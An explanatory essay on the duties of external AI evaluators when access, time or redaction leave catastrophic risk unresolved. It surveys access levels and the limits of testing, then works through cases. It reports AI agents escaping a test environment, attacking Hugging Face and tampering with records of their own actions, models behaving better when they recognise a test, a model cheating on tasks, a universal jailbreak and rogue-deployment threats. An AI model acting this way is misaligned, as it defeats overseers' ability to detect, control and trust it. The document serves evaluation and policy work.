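# What AI evaluators owe when they cannot rule out catastrophic risk

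## What external evaluators do and why a test can fail to rule out a risk

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test its models or inspect its safety practices. Much of their work on the most advanced models, known as frontier models, concerns catastrophic risk: mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of control over AI systems. A developer (the company that builds the model) can use the results to help decide whether a release is safe, and governments and the public can use them to check the developer's claims about itself.

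Sometimes an evaluator's tests find nothing alarming, but the evaluator had too little access to the model, or too little time with it, to rule out a risk. Neither law nor professional practice has settled what the evaluator should do then, whom it should tell, or how soon.

### Who the evaluators are and on what terms they work

Two of the best-known private evaluators are METR and Apollo Research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they do give it a significant amount of free model usage. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Government evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center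 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI is also one of METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help.

Most of this work happens by invitation, and in the United States even government testing has been voluntary. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, described OpenAI, Google and others submitting models for White House review while officials pressed Meta to do the same. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary hacking tests, but an official would not immediately say how the administration would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still not public the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed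 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary safety commitments. The commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to the summary by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

Since then some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first partners. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer and have, at least in principle, access like that of its own staff. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week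 stay.

Evaluators' access to unreleased models comes with confidentiality obligations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. Developers also commonly hold a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. The scope of this right varies considerably between agreements. Anthropic could redact any passage of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or veto its publication, but did neither. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could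 disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. The terms allow redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

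### Kinds of access

A developer can grant or withhold several kinds of access separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they get no access before release and have to test the commercial product, whose safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. With black-box access, they send queries before release and read the outputs. This access can include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) or a "helpful-only" version that has not had the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability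 to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives them access to everything, including the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and the means to alter them.

Each higher level of access makes new techniques possible. Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed, and working directly on a model's internals has uncovered capabilities that querying missed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue that finding latent risks requires understanding model internals. Greater access also carries more risk for the developer. An outsider may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for example by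 keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled interface, though they concede that some of the privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome to use at scale.

It helps an evaluator to know what the model was trained on, how the developer will deploy it, what the developer's own tests found and which safeguards are in place. Without this information, the evaluator may not be able to tell, for example, whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or has hidden instructions not to answer. What a developer shares about its own test results can range from a bare assurance, such as a yes-or-no statement about whether they contradict the evaluator's findings, to full reports with transcripts.

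The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get far less time, in some cases about a week. They write that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

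They combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to the Code's three descriptions of "appropriate" access.

| Level | Model access | Information | Wording in the Code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
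| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the evaluation |

The matching is the researchers' own reading, since the Code does not spell out what its phrases require.

Their taxonomy is for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Inspecting a company requires a different kind of access, to its records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late for some dangers, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. METR had an early form of this wider access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage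 Risk Report* (2025). It read redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

An evaluator who sees a model complete a dangerous task in a test knows that the model can do it, but learns much less if the model fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper bound. The evaluator may have phrased the task badly or given the model the wrong tools, and there is no principled method for telling whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

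Their main example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who had taken the first figure as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of at least twenty.

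How well an evaluator must draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat. For misuse by people, the evaluator has to do it better than the attackers, which Barnett and Thiergart think is possible in principle. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and helpful-only models, as long as nobody steals the model. If the threat is a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, the evaluator has to find everything the model can do, and the model may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at eliciting them. Evaluators also won't test for dangers nobody has thought of.

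Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. They wrote in 2024 about models that needed a lot of help from scaffolding, and acknowledged that later models' abilities might be easier to draw out. But measurement has not become easier overall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

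The number of trials also limits what a test can rule out. Suppose an evaluator puts a model through 300 trials and it never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. At the conventional 95% level of confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would do so about 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean trials. These figures assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

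A test result that shows no sign of danger can also become outdated. UK AISI suggests testing a model again when its developer makes significant changes, such as connecting it to web search, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

### Three outcomes, and four ways to reach the third

An assessment can end in one of three ways. The evaluator may find a catastrophic risk. The evaluator may reasonably exclude one, which requires good grounds but not proof. For example, the model may perform far below the level the harm would require, or the safeguards may hold up under serious attack. Finally, the result is inconclusive if the evaluator neither finds a risk nor has good grounds to exclude one. An inconclusive result describes the state of the evidence and is not a finding of medium risk, because the true risk could be negligible or severe.

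The second outcome does occur, even if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests alone cannot produce it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the review left that question open.

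A test can be inconclusive for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The most direct is that the developer refuses access. An evaluator who cannot see the model's chain of thought or use a version without refusals may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a capability or is not showing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names Apollo, METR and CAISI as evaluators that lack both the access and the time for rigorous testing.

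The effect of too little time is less visible, because the report of a hurried test can read exactly like the report of a thorough one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models (5%) have some dangerous capability, and a test never raises a false alarm. A thorough version of the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, so it flags 45 and misses 5. About 0.5% of the 955 models with a clean result are then dangerous. A shortened version that catches only 30% flags 15 and misses 35, so about 3.6% of the 985 models with a clean result are dangerous. Both evaluators would report that they found no evidence of the capability, but a model that passed the shorter test is nearly seven times as likely to have it. Real evaluators rarely know their catch rate. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.6% in this example.

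The effect of redaction depends on who is kept from the evidence. If a developer redacts documents before the evaluator reads them, the evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. If the developer instead removes evidence from the finished report, the evaluator may know the answer, but readers have to take it on trust. This happened in METR's study of Anthropic, where the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but let METR state its overall conclusions about risk.

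The last cause is that many frontier models can tell, at least some of the time, that they are in a test, and they may behave better when they do. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, traced its rise from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run with OpenAI, on how evaluation awareness affects the model o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers deleted the parts of the model's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

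Reading the chain of thought is only a partial defence, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internals found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed awareness in 0.8%. More trials don't help if the model recognises the test, because even 30,000 runs without misbehaviour would only show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

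Apollo therefore asks for fine-tuning, access to activations, and the use of any tool the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. It argues that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff had, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo earns its income from evaluations, so it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. Its advice to assume that awareness distorts every black-box test also goes further than the o3 figures support, since the model in that experiment still misbehaved often enough to be caught. But the researchers could measure the distortion only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

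A developer could remove the first three causes fairly quickly by opening its files, extending the deadline or withdrawing its redactions. Addressing evaluation awareness would require deeper access and research that nobody has finished. Some uncertainty would remain even then. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months. METR noted that, in its work at Anthropic, both its own researchers and the company's were significantly uncertain about what much of the evidence meant.

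Suppose an evaluator has had a week to test a model and has seen nothing wrong, but cannot put the chance of a dangerous capability below a few per cent. People disagree about whether the evaluator owes anyone more than the report it agreed to write. Some think the developer must resolve the doubt. Others think the evaluator must at least publish what it could not check, and others that it should take the concern to the company's board and then to government. Some want a law that requires the evaluator to report, while others would rather protect individual employees who speak up. People also disagree about how large the remaining chance of catastrophe must be before the evaluator has to act, and whether it then has days or months to do so.

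## Cases in which evaluators lacked access, time or evidence

Since 2025, evaluators have several times ended an assessment without the evidence they needed. The important facts in each case are what the evaluator lacked, what it could not conclude as a result, whom it told, and what happened next. The best documented case is an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

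In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

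For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators' second draft noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The investigators estimated that the agents in this final collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant communication. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts that they eventually read or analysed.

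The investigators still could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody could test the model in new situations. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request it. OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times.

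OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. Several other subjects were out of scope:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
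- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

The third of these bears most directly on catastrophic risk. The investigators could learn a lot about what the agents had done, but the terms of their investigation did not let them examine how much worse it might have been.

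The investigators found that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot. Even within the agreed scope, they could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. They thought successful large-scale tampering was unlikely, because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts as well.

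Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. Copies of the same model had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

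The investigators reported first to OpenAI, in private drafts, one of which contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public version and allowed only 30 raw excerpts, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Although METR stood by its substantive conclusions, it acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

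The independent public report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. It ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. Five weeks later, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about the incident and similar risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). One of the investigators went further than the joint report in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The investigator made clear that the essay did not represent METR or the other investigators.

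The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two of METR's proposals for a fuller investigation. Investigators could search a model's training data for similar incidents, and they could have parts of that data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. Both would help explain how the behaviour arose, which was out of scope at OpenAI.

The developers responded by promising more access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company was unilaterally committing to embedded evaluators, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI later made a similar commitment. They judge the OpenAI investigation and METR's earlier pilot at Anthropic valuable but limited, with few evaluators, short stays and a narrow range of subjects.

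A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then presented the result as an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted a law requiring this if companies would not volunteer it. The criticism of the terms is fair on scope and redaction. But OpenAI also tripled the time on site and supplied data that filled the most serious gap, because the investigators had told it what was missing.

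### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The investigation at OpenAI examined a known incident. Earlier in the year, METR had run a broader pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents working inside the companies might already be able to escape control. The pilot covered February 16 to March 16. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, presents the results.

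METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies were using them. It examined the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and how the companies monitored them. Some of the information came from the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The terms also allowed a company to leave the exercise without a public announcement, an option METR called a "silent exit".

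METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The weak word "plausibly" reflects what METR was in a position to know. It had grounds to take the danger seriously, but a judgement of plausibility does not quantify the risk. A minimal rogue deployment would become a catastrophe only if the agents kept going and did great harm before anyone stopped them.

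The evidence also went out of date quickly. The findings describe the models and safeguards of February and March, and METR published them about two months after that period ended. By July OpenAI was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The companies had some supporting detail removed from the report. METR stated that, except where marked in the text, the missing material was not important to its conclusions. This is much better for readers than an unexplained gap, but they must still rely on METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and the companies have seen. METR told the companies and the public, and the report was the main form of escalation (taking a concern past the people first told of it, to someone with more authority to act).

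METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026 and a proposal for how developers could work with METR to produce evidence and share it with the public.

METR's access at Anthropic varied widely between two reviews published that autumn. For its October review of what Anthropic had written about misalignment, METR had only the company's internal risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and noted that they did not have the access Anthropic had since announced for embedded evaluators. The November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic heavily redacted the published version, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important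 evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

More access would not have been enough for Apollo Research to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo reportedly gave no formal assessment in early 2026 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic is said to have disclosed this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests.

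On this account, Apollo lacked usable evidence, so it could neither clear the model nor raise an alarm about it. Declining to give an assessment at least prevented anyone from treating a clean result as reassurance. But it gave no guidance to Anthropic, a regulator or the public on what to do about a model whose behaviour Apollo could not judge, and Anthropic released the model.

In May another outside evaluator, METR (2026), reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model might automate AI research. METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. It promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Outside criticism can thus lead a developer to revise its safety case in public. But METR's review covered an argument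 about automated research, and it could not replace the tests of the model's behaviour that Apollo had been unable to rely on.

METR had a related difficulty in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it good access, including the final model, a version without safety restrictions and the model's raw chain of thought. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable, according to eWeek's July 2026 article on the evaluation.

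The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, and more days of the same testing would not have closed the gap. METR would have needed different tasks or a principled way to score a model that cheats. METR (2026) reported the problem publicly and disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. About two weeks later, copies of this model were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A firmer time horizon estimate would not have predicted the attack, because time horizons measure how much a model can do and not whether it will respect limits, so the cheating was arguably the more relevant warning.

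### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI made changes and said its own campaign of outside testing had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

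OpenAI had shown the institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that did the monitoring. But the institute did not get to properly test the version the public would use. It could conclude that an earlier version was vulnerable, but not that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Both facts became public, and OpenAI released the model. Other outsiders had taken part in OpenAI's testing, although OpenAI organised the work and reported the outcome. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, therefore went slightly too far in concluding that everyone had to rely on OpenAI's word.

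In September the institute had even less access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing before release. The White House had reportedly asked for US testing to come first, and reportedly reversed that request in October. The institute could still test the model after release, as any customer could, but the results could not inform the decision to release it.

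Anthropic had been more open in the spring, when it gave the institute unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7 to test for cyber capabilities and misalignment. So access depended on a company's willingness, and apparently also on the wishes of a foreign government. The institute did not lose it because it lacked skill or because Anthropic objected to outside testing as such.

The public learned of this from the press. The institute had no result to publish, and a statement that it had not tested a model would not have shown whether the model was dangerous. Ruberry described fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. The US testing framework was not public at the time, so if American officials did test the model first, outsiders could not easily find out how thoroughly.

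### How testing has changed since 2025

Complaints about too little testing time predate all of these cases. In 2025, press reports described developers cutting the time for safety testing to days or weeks. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators still got about a week.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has compared companies' external testing in successive editions of its safety index, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. The following findings from its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, cover the four companies that reported the most.

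| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Unreleased version with full chain of thought | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought for those who need it | Results from before release need OpenAI's approval |
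| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Model with safety filters switched off | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated | Helpful-only model | Not stated |

The institute had little or nothing to compare for the other five companies. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, it found no public mention of outside testing before release, and it found no details of such testing in the document xAI published about its model. Z.ai answered in the survey that it had not commissioned any outside testing.

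The times given are the longest any evaluator had, so others may have had less. Even three full weeks contain only 15 working days, and the EU Code of Practice describes 20 as appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators have not gained time since the previous edition. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) listed the same two to three weeks of access for OpenAI's GPT-5. It listed three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google DeepMind's longest access period has since become shorter. xAI had reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 without naming the evaluators, and by 2026 the details were missing altogether.

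Companies have become more open about who does the testing. Google DeepMind named its outside testers in 2026, which it had not done in 2025. Meta, which had previously made no mention of external testing, listed eight organisations. Its external tests were also finished before it made Muse Spark widely available to its own staff. In both editions, OpenAI's external tests came after broad internal deployment, too late to affect the risks of using the model inside the company.

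The largest change came after the index closed. In November, OpenAI began embedded assessments of six weeks or four months with outside partners, which give evaluators far longer than a pre-release test does. But this is a different kind of work from pre-release testing, and a team that studies a company's monitoring for four months may still get only two weeks with a new model before its release.

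### What companies do with the findings

In most of these cases the developer took some action after hearing from the evaluator. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to find out how common that is. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

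The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings, in which the evaluator had found evidence of something involving an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

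The researchers found a company's public account of what it did in response, and why, for only 25 of the 179 findings, or about one in seven. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem quietly to avoid advertising a weakness or explaining to attackers how the new safeguard works. It may also announce a change without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. Under the study's definition, either would count as no response. The true share of findings that led to some action could therefore be much higher than one in seven, but public documents cannot show how much higher. The study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify.

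Casper also co-wrote both papers by Charnock and colleagues, which argue for deeper access. He and his co-authors on the Belfer study favour formal rules on access, response and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. The strict definition helps their argument for such rules. Still, a looser definition seems unlikely to help members of the public who want to know whether a company has dealt with a danger, because they cannot check a fix that was never announced.

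Evaluators sometimes cannot verify a developer's documented response to their findings. UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said publicly that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not confirm this.

The public record also leaves out much of what evaluators learn. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, and gave some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the final decision on what their own system or model cards include about outside tests. A company that used the silent exit from METR's pilot would not appear in the report. Researchers can therefore study only the cases that somebody was free to discuss, and these may not be the worst.

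Inconclusive results are even harder to trace. The Belfer figures cover responses to adverse findings, so they exclude evaluators that found nothing because they had a week instead of a month, and those that never received the model. They also do not show whether such evaluators asked for more time or how developers answered those that did.

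## The view that the developer carries the duty: contracts, the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

One view is that when an evaluator cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer has to deal with the uncertainty. On this view, the evaluator runs the agreed tests and tells the developer plainly what it could not establish. The developer then decides whether to give more access, add safeguards, delay the release or inform a regulator, and is accountable for that decision. EU law and the main US state laws mostly follow this pattern, placing duties on developers and almost none on the evaluators who test their models.

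### Why the developer might be the right party

A developer usually knows far more about its model than the outside evaluators it invites in. It has the training data, usage logs, its own test results and its release plans. When METR's investigators at OpenAI noticed that their transcripts were incomplete, only OpenAI could supply the rest.

The developer also controls the remedies. It can open its files, extend a deadline, postpone a release or take a model off the market. An evaluator can do none of these, so its warning helps only if it reaches someone who can. If a result is inconclusive because the developer allowed only one week of testing, it seems natural to make the developer responsible for allowing a second week.

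Dividing the duty between the developer and the evaluator could weaken it. If both had a duty to raise the alarm and a model released after a week of testing did serious harm, the developer could argue that the evaluator never objected, and the evaluator could argue that a week was too short to find anything. A regulator avoids this dispute by holding only the developer accountable. The developer also earns the revenue from the release and can pay a large fine, whereas some evaluators are small nonprofits.

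Reporting only to the developer protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details among people who can act on them. Anyone who had learned UK AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before OpenAI fixed it could have used it. An inconclusive result is also compatible with a harmless model, so an evaluator who took every such result to the government or the press would raise many false alarms.

Finally, developers mostly choose which evaluators to invite. A developer that expected evaluators to bypass it might choose more compliant ones or invite nobody, and outsiders would then know even less about its next model. METR admitted that a similar worry had influenced some of its drafting at OpenAI. That supports the argument, but it also shows that an evaluator hoping for another invitation may soften what it writes.

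The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sets out much of the reasoning behind this view in its report on third-party assessments. The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. Outside assessors can confirm the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also test the model with their own methods or provide expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how deep the assessment should go, depending on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it.

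The Forum's report supports the premises of this view more than the conclusion, because it does not argue that evaluators should report only to developers and does not discuss escalation. One of its recommendations lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the errors that reviewers should catch, which counts against a developer that treats an inconclusive test as good news.

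The "minimum necessary" rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide what is necessary before the work starts, but an evaluator may discover what it needs only halfway through, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

For now, most of what a private evaluator owes comes from its contract. A contract could handle inconclusive results well by requiring the developer to answer each reported limitation in writing before release, and by allowing the evaluator to say publicly that a limitation exists. METR had something like that permission for its November assessment at Anthropic. But a developer can refuse such clauses, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe take no part in the negotiation.

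### What the EU Code requires on outside evaluation

Laws can impose terms on developers that an evaluator could not negotiate. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk. It means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

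That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

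The commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, bind the developers that sign. The chapter sets conditions that evaluators must meet to qualify for work or for protection, but it does not require them to report anything.

Before release, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need. Independent evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free of its control.

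The chapter allows two exceptions. One lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has since been through the full risk assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This exception should seldom cover a new flagship model, which normally outscores its predecessors, but it could well cover a smaller, cheaper version. The developer itself judges whether a model qualifies, and must justify that judgement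 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

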